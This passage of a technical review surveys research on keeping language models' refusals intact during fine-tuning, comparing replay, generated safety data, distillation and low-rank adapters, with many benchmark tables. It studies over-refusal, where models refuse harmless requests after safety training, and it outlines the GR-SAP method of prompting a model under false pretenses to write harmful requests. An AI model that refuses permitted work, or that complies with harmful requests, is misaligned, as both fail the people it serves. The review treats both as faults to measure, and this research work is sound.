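*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes replay in a model built for actual use. Jupiter-N is a version of Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super with added training in Welsh, British culture and operating a computer through text commands. Nvidia published Nemotron's training data, so Drayson could replay both generated and original data.

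The unmodified Nemotron generated the answers and reasoning in about 10,000 replay examples. Of these, 8,200 used prompts from UltraChat, a public dataset. Another 15,000 replay examples came from Nemotron's original instruction-following data. Together, the replay examples made up 22% of the examples but about 10% of the tokens, because the computer-use examples were very long.

| Test | Nemotron | Jupiter-N |
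|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks in a terminal | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| Welsh science questions | 54.0% | 72.0% |
| Precise instructions, reasoning off | 79.9% | 81.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Harmful agent tasks, reasoning off (lower is better) | 78.6% | 73.4% |
| Harmful agent tasks, reasoning on (lower is better) | 55.4% | 53.8% |

Jupiter-N learned its new skills without losing the old ones that Drayson tested. But he also used a low-rank adapter and a single pass through the data, and he didn't do a 120-billion-parameter run without replay, so the results can't show how much replay contributed.

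In pilot runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the instruction-following score fell from 88.7% to 86.1% after fine-tuning without generated replay, but only to 88.2% with it. The mathematics score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and to 81.1% with it. The generated examples were chat and instructions, so replay may have preserved only the skills they covered. Drayson changed other settings between the runs, though, and does not present them as a controlled comparison.

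The harmful-task results are among the few safety measurements in this literature. They come from 110 tasks, so the improvement with reasoning off amounts to about six tasks. The original Nemotron already had a high rate of harmful completions, so these results are a weak test of whether replay can preserve firm refusals.

### Behaviour that the samples rarely contain

Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier over the conversations they had sampled from Llama 3 70B, the model that Ding and Wang used. It flagged less than 1% of them, mostly for specialised advice such as medical or financial guidance. Violent crime accounted for 0.001%, suicide and self-harm for 0.004% and indiscriminate weapons for 0.014%. At those rates, a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about one on violent crime, four on self-harm and 14 on weapons. The chance of having none at all on violent crime is

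$$(1-0.00001)^{100{,}000}\approx 37\%$$

A developer would need about 10 million samples to expect 100 such conversations, which would take roughly 6,000 GPU-hours at the speed Xu and colleagues report. The true share of harmful requests may be higher, because a classifier that judges the whole conversation can label it safe if the model refused a harmful request.

Filtering can make the shortage of refusals worse. Xu and colleagues suggest using a quality score to remove "repetitions or refusals", and most of their ready-made filters keep the longest answers, which tends to remove short refusals. A developer who wants to preserve safety should check what the filter discards.

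More ordinary samples may not make up for the missing ones. Li, Cao and colleagues show that the average change on old prompts is at most the change on the sampled prompts plus a term for the gaps between them:

$$\text{average change}\;\le\;\text{change on sampled prompts}+L\times\text{average distance to the nearest sample}$$

Here L measures how sharply the change in behaviour can vary between similar prompts. For general knowledge, L may be fairly small, since a model that still answers one chemistry question well will probably still answer similar ones well. Whether a model refuses can depend on a few words, as with killing a process and killing a person, so for refusals L may be large, and a harmless sample may do little to preserve refusals of similar harmful prompts.

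General benchmarks would not reveal the loss, because MMLU, grade-school mathematics and tests of following precise instructions contain almost no requests that a model should refuse. A model could stop refusing altogether and keep the same scores. The developer has to sample refusals deliberately to preserve them, as Fang and colleagues do with their list of safety topics.

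## Can safety examples preserve refusals without making the model refuse too much?

Freely sampled text contains few refusals, so Fang and colleagues designed GR-SAP (generative replay for safety alignment preservation), which directly prompts the original model to write harmful requests. Mixing the resulting examples into fine-tuning greatly lowers the rate of harmful answers, often below the original model's rate. They did not test whether the model also starts to refuse harmless requests, but researchers who have tested similar training usually find that it does.

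### How GR-SAP makes its examples

In the prompt, Fang and colleagues falsely tell the model that it has just refused a request that raised concerns about some topic, such as theft, and ask it to repeat the request and explain the refusal. They also write the start of the model's reply, up to the quotation mark where the request would begin, so the natural continuation is a harmful request. They sample 512 continuations for each of 38 topics, about 19,500 in total, then drop the requests with the highest and lowest perplexity, near-duplicates, and off-topic requests.

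The original model answers the remaining requests, and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, checks the answers. When WildGuard flags an answer as unsafe, Fang and colleagues resend the request with a line saying that it is harmful and asking the model to refuse, then keep the new answer. Usually fewer than 10% of the answers need this correction, but corrected answers make up half of the safety examples used in training, if there are enough of them.

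Safety examples make up 10% of the training set, so a run with 7,168 examples for grade-school mathematics includes about 717 safety examples. Preparing the data for one model takes about 13 minutes on a single H100 GPU.

### How close is the generated data to the original?

Fang and colleagues split the difference between the original and generated data into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,\hat C)=\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\hat D)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

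C is the distribution of the original safety examples, and Ĉ is the distribution of the generated ones. D and D̂ are the corresponding distributions of requests. For a request x, μ gives the answers in the original dataset, and p₀ gives the original model's answers. The first term therefore measures the mismatch between requests, and the second measures the mismatch between answers. The equation is correct, but Fang and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their claim that both terms are small.

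They compare the requests using MAUVE, a similarity score that Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MAUVE* for comparing machine-written and human text. It converts the texts in both datasets into vectors, groups them into clusters and compares how each dataset's texts are distributed across the clusters. In theory, the score reaches 1 only when the two distributions are identical. The generated requests scored 0.455 against OLMo 2's original safety data, while three public safety datasets averaged 0.293. The generated data is closer to the original than the public data is, but a score of 0.455 hardly shows that the mismatch is small.

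MAUVE scores also can't be converted into the KL divergence in the equation. They depend on a scaling constant, which Fang and colleagues set to 2, and *SOL* (2026) shows they vary with the number of samples and clusters. The KL divergence is infinite if the original data contains a request that the generator can never produce. Fang and colleagues rule out some requests by capping their length at 256 tokens and filtering them.

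They did not measure the answer mismatch, but argue that it must be negligible because language models fit their training data well. But even a tiny average mismatch per token can add up over a long answer until their bound on the loss of safety no longer guarantees anything. The equation also assumes that the answers come straight from the original model. The corrected answers, up to half of the safety examples, came from a different prompt, so the theory doesn't cover the data they trained on.

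### Most of the gain comes from corrected answers

The table shows average rates of harmful answers on four sets of test requests. Except in the "Original model" column, the rates are also averages over five fine-tuning tasks. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets, mixed in at the same 10%.

| Model | Original model | Task data only | With Aegis | With BeaverTails | With GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
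| OLMo 2 7B | 0.60% | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.73% | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.39% | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.25% | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

Accuracy on the new tasks mostly changed by less than a percentage point with GR-SAP, although it fell by nine points for Mistral on one task.

OLMo 2 was the only model that allowed a comparison with the original safety data. Its rate was 0.60% with the original data mixed in and 0.50% with generated data. This is consistent with the claim that generated data can replace the original, but the test is weak because fine-tuning had raised OLMo 2's rate by only 0.35 percentage points, which left little increase for either dataset to prevent.

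Fine-tuning did more damage to Llama 3, and most of the improvement came from correcting the unsafe answers in the generated data. Using that data unedited gave a rate of 5.91%, barely better than the 6.28% with no safety data. Filtering the requests and dropping the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 4.99%. Correcting those answers instead of dropping them lowered it to 0.58%, compared with 3.73% for the original model. In this experiment, replaying the model's own behaviour preserved some safety at best, while teaching it new refusals made it much safer than it was before fine-tuning.

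The results with more safety data fit this reading. With 10% safety data in mathematics training, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 0.86% of WildJailbreak requests. With 30%, the rate rose to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues suspect that the extra data adds noise. Alternatively, corrected answers may have run short, so that most of the added examples were the model's ordinary answers. Training on those would pull the model back towards its original rate of 10.50%. Reporting the number of corrected examples at each level would help decide between these explanations.

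WildGuard both selected the answers to correct and graded the final models, so any blind spot in the classifier would affect the training data and the test in the same way.

### Public safety data can help or harm

BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe, even though Fang and colleagues had removed the answers labelled unsafe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with only one safety example for every 100 task examples. Llama 3's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 20.24% with task data alone to 59.23% with randomly chosen BeaverTails examples added. One BeaverTails example asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe answer goes along with the request. The original Llama 3 refused that request, so training on the example teaches it to be less safe.

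BeaverTails can improve safety in some settings. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama 2 on medicine, law and code in turn. Mixing in 10% BeaverTails data raised the model's final safety score from 43.6 to 64.8 out of 100, compared with 91.4 for the original model. Their score combines refusals with truthfulness and social bias, which may partly explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also retested GR-SAP's data under harsher conditions, with a learning rate 100 times higher and one safety example per 100 task examples. The data lowered the ASR from 20.24% to 11.99% for Llama 3, from 19.06% to 9.97% for Qwen2.5 and from 78.75% to 53.67% for Mistral. It therefore also helps outside the original study, but Aegis did better on Llama 3 and Mistral.

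They then chose examples where the reference answer was a much clearer refusal than the model's own answer. With GR-SAP's data, this selection cut Llama 3's ASR further, to 3.40%. In their tests with different amounts of publicly available safety data, over-refusal generally rose as ASR fell.

### What happens to harmless requests

Fang and colleagues' task scores don't measure over-refusal, because they come from mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which are unlikely to trigger refusals. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) provide the closest available evidence in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They had Llama 3 8B answer each of 5,000 disguised harmful requests 64 times, and used three classifiers to find the requests it sometimes answered harmfully. They then trained the model on the hardest half of these, each paired with one of its own safe answers.

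| Training | ASR | Refusals of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hard harmful requests | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| The same, with an equal number of harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

The training made the model much safer on this test but far less useful. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised refusals of the look-alikes only to 32.4%, so most of the increase came from the safety examples. GR-SAP probably causes less over-refusal, because nine-tenths of its training data is for the new task. But its corrected answers teach similar behavior, and nobody has measured how much over-refusal they cause.

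The same problem appeared when *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on self-generated refusals of harmful political requests. The model's rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute excessive refusals to the harmless wording in harmful requests, which training also pairs with a refusal. A model that learns to refuse requests for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents may also refuse to explain how to retrieve documents from one legally. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful training requests as harmless ones with similar wording. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 3.6% of these rewrites. After training only on refusals, it refused all of them.

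The same finding suggests a remedy, which is to train on helpful answers to the rewritten requests. When the harmless part of the training data was about 22,000 general Alpaca examples, the model refused 95.8% of grade-school mathematics questions. With 248 of these matched examples instead, it refused 1.0%. Harmless examples work best when they resemble the harmful ones. However, the model trained on matched examples still refused 59.2% of a harder set of harmless requests, and its attack success rate was somewhat higher than with the Alpaca examples (2–8% across three tests, against 0–1.4%).

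### Supplied answers or the original model's outputs?

As with general replay, a developer can train the model to write the answers in the safety examples, or use the same text to keep its outputs close to the original model's. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested each method separately in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained low-rank adapters for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in sequence: completing Python code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they merged its adapter into the model before starting the next.

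For replay, they added the same 500 examples to every task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, with helpful answers. All came from WildJailbreak, so the method needs no original data, though it does need public substitutes. They kept only requests that the original model had handled correctly. The training objective was

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,L_{\text{answers}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{distillation}}$$

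L_answers is the ordinary next-token loss on the supplied answers. L_distillation is the average squared difference between the two models' logits, the raw scores that determine their output probabilities. Setting each of α and β to 0 or 1 gives ordinary training, supplied answers alone, distillation alone, or both together.

The table shows averages over three task orders. The ASR covers 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench test. The other columns show refusals of harmless requests in XSTest and in the harder OR-Bench.

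| Model | Training | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Supplied answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original model | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
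| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Supplied answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Distillation kept both models within six percentage points of their original scores on every measure, so Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests and Llama still refused three-quarters of the harmless OR-Bench requests. Training on supplied answers nearly eliminated harmful answers in both models, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the OR-Bench requests.

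The gap between the two signals is surprising because the original Mistral already refused every harmful request in the replay set, so supplied refusals can't have worked by correcting bad answers to those requests. The gap more likely comes from when each loss stops changing the model. Distillation stops once the new model matches the original's probability of refusing, whereas training on a fixed refusal keeps raising that probability towards 1. The model saw each example nine times over the three tasks, and the extra training towards refusal may have made it refuse other requests more often, including harmless ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test this explanation. Training on refusals freshly sampled from the original model would be a good test, because it would remove the extra pressure to refuse on average.

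Combining the signals reduced the over-refusal caused by supplied answers, but on Mistral it also reduced the safety gain. Both weights were fixed at 1 and not tuned, so other weights might give a different balance.

The main contrast seems robust. It held with three random seeds for one task order. It also held in a single-order test of Gemma 2 9B, where over-refusal on OR-Bench was 79.0% originally, 91.6% with supplied answers and 82.4% with distillation. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado reran ordinary training with the same batches and number of updates as replay, its results changed by no more than 3.3 points. Matching refusal rates don't prove that a distilled model refuses the same requests as the original. Showing that would require comparing the two models' answers request by request.

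Scores on the three new tasks were similar under every method. For example, Mistral's code-completion score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1. Its refusal rate on OR-Bench varied much more, from 3.9% to 66.4%.

### The order of the tasks

After ordinary training, both models were less safe than the original in all six possible task orders, but the drop in safety varied widely. The table gives the ASR for the two orders that end with each task.

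| Last task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 57.9%, 67.1% | 19.6%, 24.6% |
| German summaries | 62.5%, 73.8% | 27.9%, 33.8% |
| Science questions | 74.6%, 76.2% | 43.3%, 52.1% |

The harm from science questions depends on the training that came before. When Llama learned them first, its ASR rose only from 5.8% to 10.4%. A later task can also reverse some of the harm. In one order, Mistral's ASR fell from 72.9% to 57.9% when code completion came last. Repeated training on one kind of task can also do harm. Three successive rounds of Python training raised the ASR by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

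With both replay signals, the order mattered much less. Final ASRs ranged from 6.2% to 8.8% for Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% for Llama.

Task order can change which method looks safer, so testing only one order can mislead. Bach and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks in two orders. In one order, the final attack success rate (ASR) was 15.5% with EWC and 7.8% with ordinary training on a random subset of the data. In the other, the rates were 12.8% and 15.5%, respectively.

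### Changing the mix, or projecting the weights instead

Adding harmless examples to the replay set partly reduces over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept the set at 500 examples and changed the mix from 70% harmful to an even split, using both training signals on Mistral. In the two task orders they tried, OR-Bench refusals fell from 58.8% to 48.0% and from 64.6% to 50.0%, still far above the original 13.0%. The attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%.

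The paper also tested SafeLoRA, which projects the weight updates. It cut Llama's average ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised OR-Bench refusals from 11.1% to 43.7%, which the paper describes as a trade-off between safety and over-refusal. For preservation, however, both changes were improvements, because they moved Llama closer to its original rates of 5.8% and 72.4%. SafeLoRA restored part of the original behaviour, including refusals that users may dislike.

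At the same threshold, SafeLoRA did not help Mistral, whose ASR was 72.4% with it and 69.6% without. In one task order, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered Mistral's ASR from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original, so SafeLoRA might do much better with tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it after training and did not measure its effect on the new tasks, so their results don't show whether it is better or worse than replay.

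### A preserved refusal direction does not guarantee safety

Some methods try to preserve refusals by preserving the model's refusal direction. To find this direction, researchers average the model's activations at one layer over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless prompts. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used cosine similarity to compare each trained model's refusal direction with the original model's.

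| Mistral 7B | Similarity to original direction | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.737 | 69.6% |
| Supplied answers | 0.718 | 1.0% |
| Distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% |

Similarity to the original direction is a poor guide to safety. Ordinary training produced the least safe model and supplied answers produced the safest, although both rotated the direction by almost the same amount. The two methods that preserved the direction well also had very different attack success rates.

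Training on supplied answers may replace a model's original mechanism for refusing, even when the attack success rate (ASR) is very low. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations and counted how many refusals disappeared. For Llama, 69% disappeared in the original model, 71% after distillation and only 6% after training on supplied answers. The last model still refused harmful requests, but its refusals no longer depended much on that direction. They may depend on another direction or layer, since the test covered only one layer and 60 prompts.

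### Choosing an objective for the original model

A developer can measure the original model's attack success rate and over-refusal before fine-tuning, because both tests need only its weights and public prompts. If both are acceptable, distillation is the better choice, because it came closest to the original on almost every measure and doesn't reward the fine-tuned model for refusing more than the original did.

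If the original model is too permissive, as Mistral was, distillation preserves the fault. The developer then needs supplied refusals or corrected answers like GR-SAP's, and many harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones. Adding distillation limits the over-refusal somewhat. A cleaner approach may be to repair the model first, check it for over-refusal, and then use it as the distillation target during later fine-tuning, but none of these studies tried that sequence.

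If the original model already refuses too much, distillation preserves its over-refusal, and training on more refusals makes it worse. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of Llama's over-refusal on OR-Bench, but the model's attack success rate rose more than sixfold. The developer could apply distillation only to harmful requests and train on supplied helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied each training signal to the whole replay set, so this combination still needs to be tested.

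## Do low-rank adapters preserve earlier behaviour?

Distillation and replay both need text that stands in for the missing data. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) needs only the original weights and the new task's data. It leaves the original weights untouched and trains a small addition to them, but this doesn't guarantee that the earlier behaviour survives. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, ordinary training with adapters made both models much less safe. Adapters often do less damage than full fine-tuning but sometimes do more, depending on the training settings.

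### How an adapter works

For each weight matrix that the developer chooses to adapt, the model uses

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

W₀ is the original matrix, which stays frozen. If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. The number r is the adapter's rank, and α sets the strength of the addition. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins.

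The original matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. At rank 16, the adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many. Matrix A reduces the 4,096 numbers in the layer's input to 16, and matrix B expands those 16 to 4,096. The adapter can therefore respond to only 16 directions in the input, but its rank doesn't limit how strongly it responds to them.

### What the frozen weights guarantee

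Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, since W₀ has not changed. This holds only if the developer trained nothing else, such as the output embeddings, and did not merge the adapter by adding BA into W₀. For some variants, removing the adapter does not restore the original model. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) describes PiSSA, which moves the strongest components of W₀ into the adapter and freezes the rest, so removing a PiSSA adapter also removes part of the original model.

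Removing the adapter is a useful way to undo a bad training run, but users talk to the model with the adapter on. The frozen weights may still push towards a refusal, while the adapter may push harder towards compliance. Being able to restore the original model exactly therefore does not show whether the adapted model is safe.

Training few weights doesn't limit the size of the change. Suppose a rank-1 adapter with α = 1 is applied to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, where every entry of B is 1 or −1 and every entry of A is 0.001 or −0.001. The adapter has only 8,192 weights, but it changes all 16.8 million entries of the matrix by 0.001. Full fine-tuning that moved each entry by 0.0001 would train 2,048 times as many weights and move the matrix a tenth as far. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) found that, in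 a simplified mathematical model of attention, forgetting set in as the adapter's update grew larger and also depended on the network's depth.

Low rank probably doesn't protect refusals, because changing them seems to take few directions. Guo and colleagues estimated that refusals are sensitive to about eight directions, and their adapters had rank 32. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because a sensitive direction is a pattern across all of a matrix's weights and may itself have high rank. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) provides more direct evidence, having used adapters to make reasoning models safe without harming their reasoning. If a low-rank update is enough to teach a model to refuse, it is presumably also enough to remove that behaviour.

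### Refusals after harmless training

Whether an adapted model stays safe therefore has to be tested. Guo and colleagues repeated their harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca with rank-32 adapters. They also tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), which trains all the weights but steers them toward flat regions of the loss, where small weight changes barely affect it. At each step, ASAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the weights from before the move. It needs only the new task's data.

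The table shows the released models, with averages over two runs.

| Model | Method | ASR after 100 examples | ASR after 5,000 | MMLU after 100 | MMLU after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (originally 6.2% ASR, 68.6% MMLU) | Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| | LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| | ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (originally 7.3% ASR, 74.3% MMLU) | Full fine-tuning | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
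| | LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
| | ASAM | 32.7% | 60.3% | 73.3% | 61.9% |

After 100 examples, the models with adapters were slightly safer than the originals and had lost almost no knowledge. After 5,000, Llama's attack success rate was about seven times the original's, while Qwen's had barely risen. ASAM helped Qwen after 100 examples but did little for Llama, and after 5,000 it protected neither model's refusals. One likely reason is that ASAM favours regions where the loss on Alpaca is flat, which may not be flat for refusals.

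Llama's LoRA results are clearer evidence that refusals are especially fragile than its full fine-tuning results were. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, the model's ASR had risen from 6.2% to 44.8%, while its MMLU score had fallen by only 3.3 points, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have noticed little change.

Extra safety training before fine-tuning did not reliably help. The Llama version trained on 256 more safety examples started with an attack success rate of 0%. After LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca, its rate rose to 24.5% with 100 examples and 58.8% with 5,000, both worse than the released model. The version trained on about 10,000 safety examples reached 11.0% and 31.2%.

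The damage was easier to repair in models fine-tuned with LoRA. After the 5,000-example run and the 50-example repair, the Llama version with 256 safety examples scored 65.6% on MMLU with LoRA, close to its original 66.5%, but only 32.7% with full fine-tuning.

The comparison probably favours LoRA, though. LoRA's learning rate was four times that of full fine-tuning (2×10⁻⁴ against 5×10⁻⁵), but *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. By that rule, the rate for full fine-tuning was too high relative to LoRA's, and Kim and colleagues had already shown that gentler settings prevent much of the damage. LoRA also used larger batches, so it made at most 20 updates on the 100 examples, starting from an adapter that had no effect. It may have preserved refusals partly because it had learned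 very little, but Guo and colleagues give no score for the new task, so we can't check.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured both task accuracy and harmful answers, although they trained only with LoRA. For each task, they chose the model version with the highest accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 45.9% to 68.5%, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.1% to 6.9%. On science questions, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 74.1% and the rate of harmful answers fell to 3.6%. An adapter can therefore learn a task well with little change in safety, at least when the answers are checkable and the training has run long enough.

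*SPQR* (2025) found that image generators fine-tuned with LoRA on harmless pictures were often at least as safe as fully fine-tuned ones. Safety fell further as the rank rose from 4 to 16.

### Does LoRA forget less, or only learn less?

A method that learns less usually forgets less too, so a fair comparison has to hold new learning constant. Biderman and colleagues trained the base model Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science.

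When trained on question-and-answer data for code, adapters of rank 16 and 64 solved 35.8% and 41.7% of test problems after four passes over the data, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best. An adapter of rank 256 reached 49.8% and caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning. Weight decay and attention dropout, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, led to about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning did.

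In mathematics, by contrast, LoRA at rank 256 almost matched full fine-tuning (63.4% against 64.2%), but it needed more passes through the data and forgot nearly as much. Biderman and colleagues judged that LoRA offered the better balance between learning and forgetting for code, and full fine-tuning for mathematics. They also found that full fine-tuning on large amounts of raw code changed the weights by a matrix with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, which may explain why low ranks learned less.

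Later studies that compare methods at equal levels of learning also have conflicting results. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught 1,000 facts, one at a time, to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. When the model had learned the facts equally well under each method, its score on a separate set of factual questions had fallen by 89% with full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA. The score fell by only 11% with their own method, but that method needs a model built with a special memory layer, which ordinary chat models lack.

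*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found no real advantage for LoRA over full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5 1.5B. On medical questions, the model learned 191 answers and forgot 264 with full fine-tuning, and learned 193 and forgot 286 with LoRA. On three other sets of questions, it learned the same number of answers with either method and forgot similar numbers.

LoRA can also learn less and forget more, as it did in the 205-million-parameter model from *Forgetting in Language Models*. Every method used a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵, the lowest that Biderman and colleagues suggest trying for LoRA, which could explain why LoRA learned less. The extra forgetting is harder to explain, but the adapter may have trained for many more steps because each run continued until the model stopped improving on unseen mathematics. The paper shows one run per method and doesn't give the rank, so the result shows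 that LoRA doesn't always forget less, but it can't establish what usually happens.

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a chat model in *PEFT-Arena*, a larger comparison. They trained models on mathematics or medicine, then tested how well the models still followed instructions, recalled facts and reasoned. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model and new subject | Test | Original | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 32 |
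|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (chat), mathematics | New subject | 27.8 | 33.9 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
| | Earlier abilities | 53.0 | 39.8 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (chat), medicine | New subject | 41.4 | 44.3 | 38.3 | 39.3 |
| | Earlier abilities | 53.0 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (base), mathematics | New subject | 35.3 | 50.6 | 42.5 | 45.4 |
| | Earlier abilities | 47.0 | 34.2 | 39.2 | 38.2 |

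With an adapter, Llama became worse at the subjects it was trained on, which suggests unsuitable settings or data. The general tests also limited the context to 1,024 tokens. The mathematics data came from a collection of reasoning traces, so the trained models may have written longer answers that the limit cut off. That would exaggerate the measured forgetting for every method.

When Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, full fine-tuning and LoRA gave similar results. Llama's mathematics score rose to 29.8% with full fine-tuning and 28.8% with LoRA, and its score on earlier abilities stayed at 52.2% with both. This fits the evidence that training on a model's own answers causes little forgetting, and it suggests that the kind of training can matter more than the number of trainable weights.

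### Learning rate, rank and target layers

Li and colleagues criticise *PEFT-Arena* for using the same learning rate for every method in supervised training and running each configuration only once. Of 64 papers on adapter methods they examined, only nine clearly repeated the training for both the new method and its main rival and reported the variation. Only seven clearly tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

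These choices can change the ranking. Huang and colleagues found the best balance with orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates the original weight matrices instead of adding to them. Li and colleagues compared six methods on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, tuning each learning rate and repeating each run three times. Orthogonal fine-tuning had no consistent advantage, and plain LoRA forgot least in six of eight comparisons. But for the smallest Qwen adapters in mathematics, they selected a high learning rate for LoRA, and LoRA forgot more than any other method. They chose the rates by performance on the new task, as most developers would, and this measure did not reveal the forgetting. They did not test full fine-tuning.

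Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, offer an explanation for why high rates are harmful. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into separate components:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component detects one direction v in the input and writes one direction u to the output, with strength σ. After full fine-tuning, the strongest components had nearly the same directions as before. After LoRA, some strong components resembled none of the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions.

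In the small language model RoBERTa, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning when both reached the same accuracy on the new task. But at high learning rates, LoRA produced more intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Keeping α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank also increased forgetting but didn't change accuracy on the new task.

They then weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics with a rank-256 adapter, reducing it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening an original component of similar strength made forgetting worse. This repair needs no data, but shrinking an intruder also shrinks the adapter's whole update. It would therefore be useful to compare it with scaling down the entire adapter by the same amount, which a developer can do after training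 by multiplying the update by a single number.

In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, higher-rank adapters generally learned more and forgot more, so rank can serve as a rough but unreliable control. When Qwen was trained on mathematics in *PEFT-Arena*, its score on earlier abilities fell from 41.7% at rank 4 to 39.2% at rank 8 and 34.9% at rank 16, then rose to 38.2% at rank 32, though each score comes from a single run.

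There is less evidence about which layers to adapt. Biderman and colleagues found that a model learned less code when they adapted only its attention matrices than when they adapted its MLP blocks. Guo and colleagues' account of refusals suggests leaving the last MLP blocks without adapters, but attention-only adapters did not prevent forgetting in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*. The damage can move to whichever weights remain trainable, as in Lee and colleagues' freezing experiments.

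### Several tasks in a row

Merging an adapter after each task means it can no longer be removed to restore the earlier model exactly, and it may also increase forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter before starting the next task. LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than fully fine-tuned ones, and those with the lowest ranks did worst. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. The researchers recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task.

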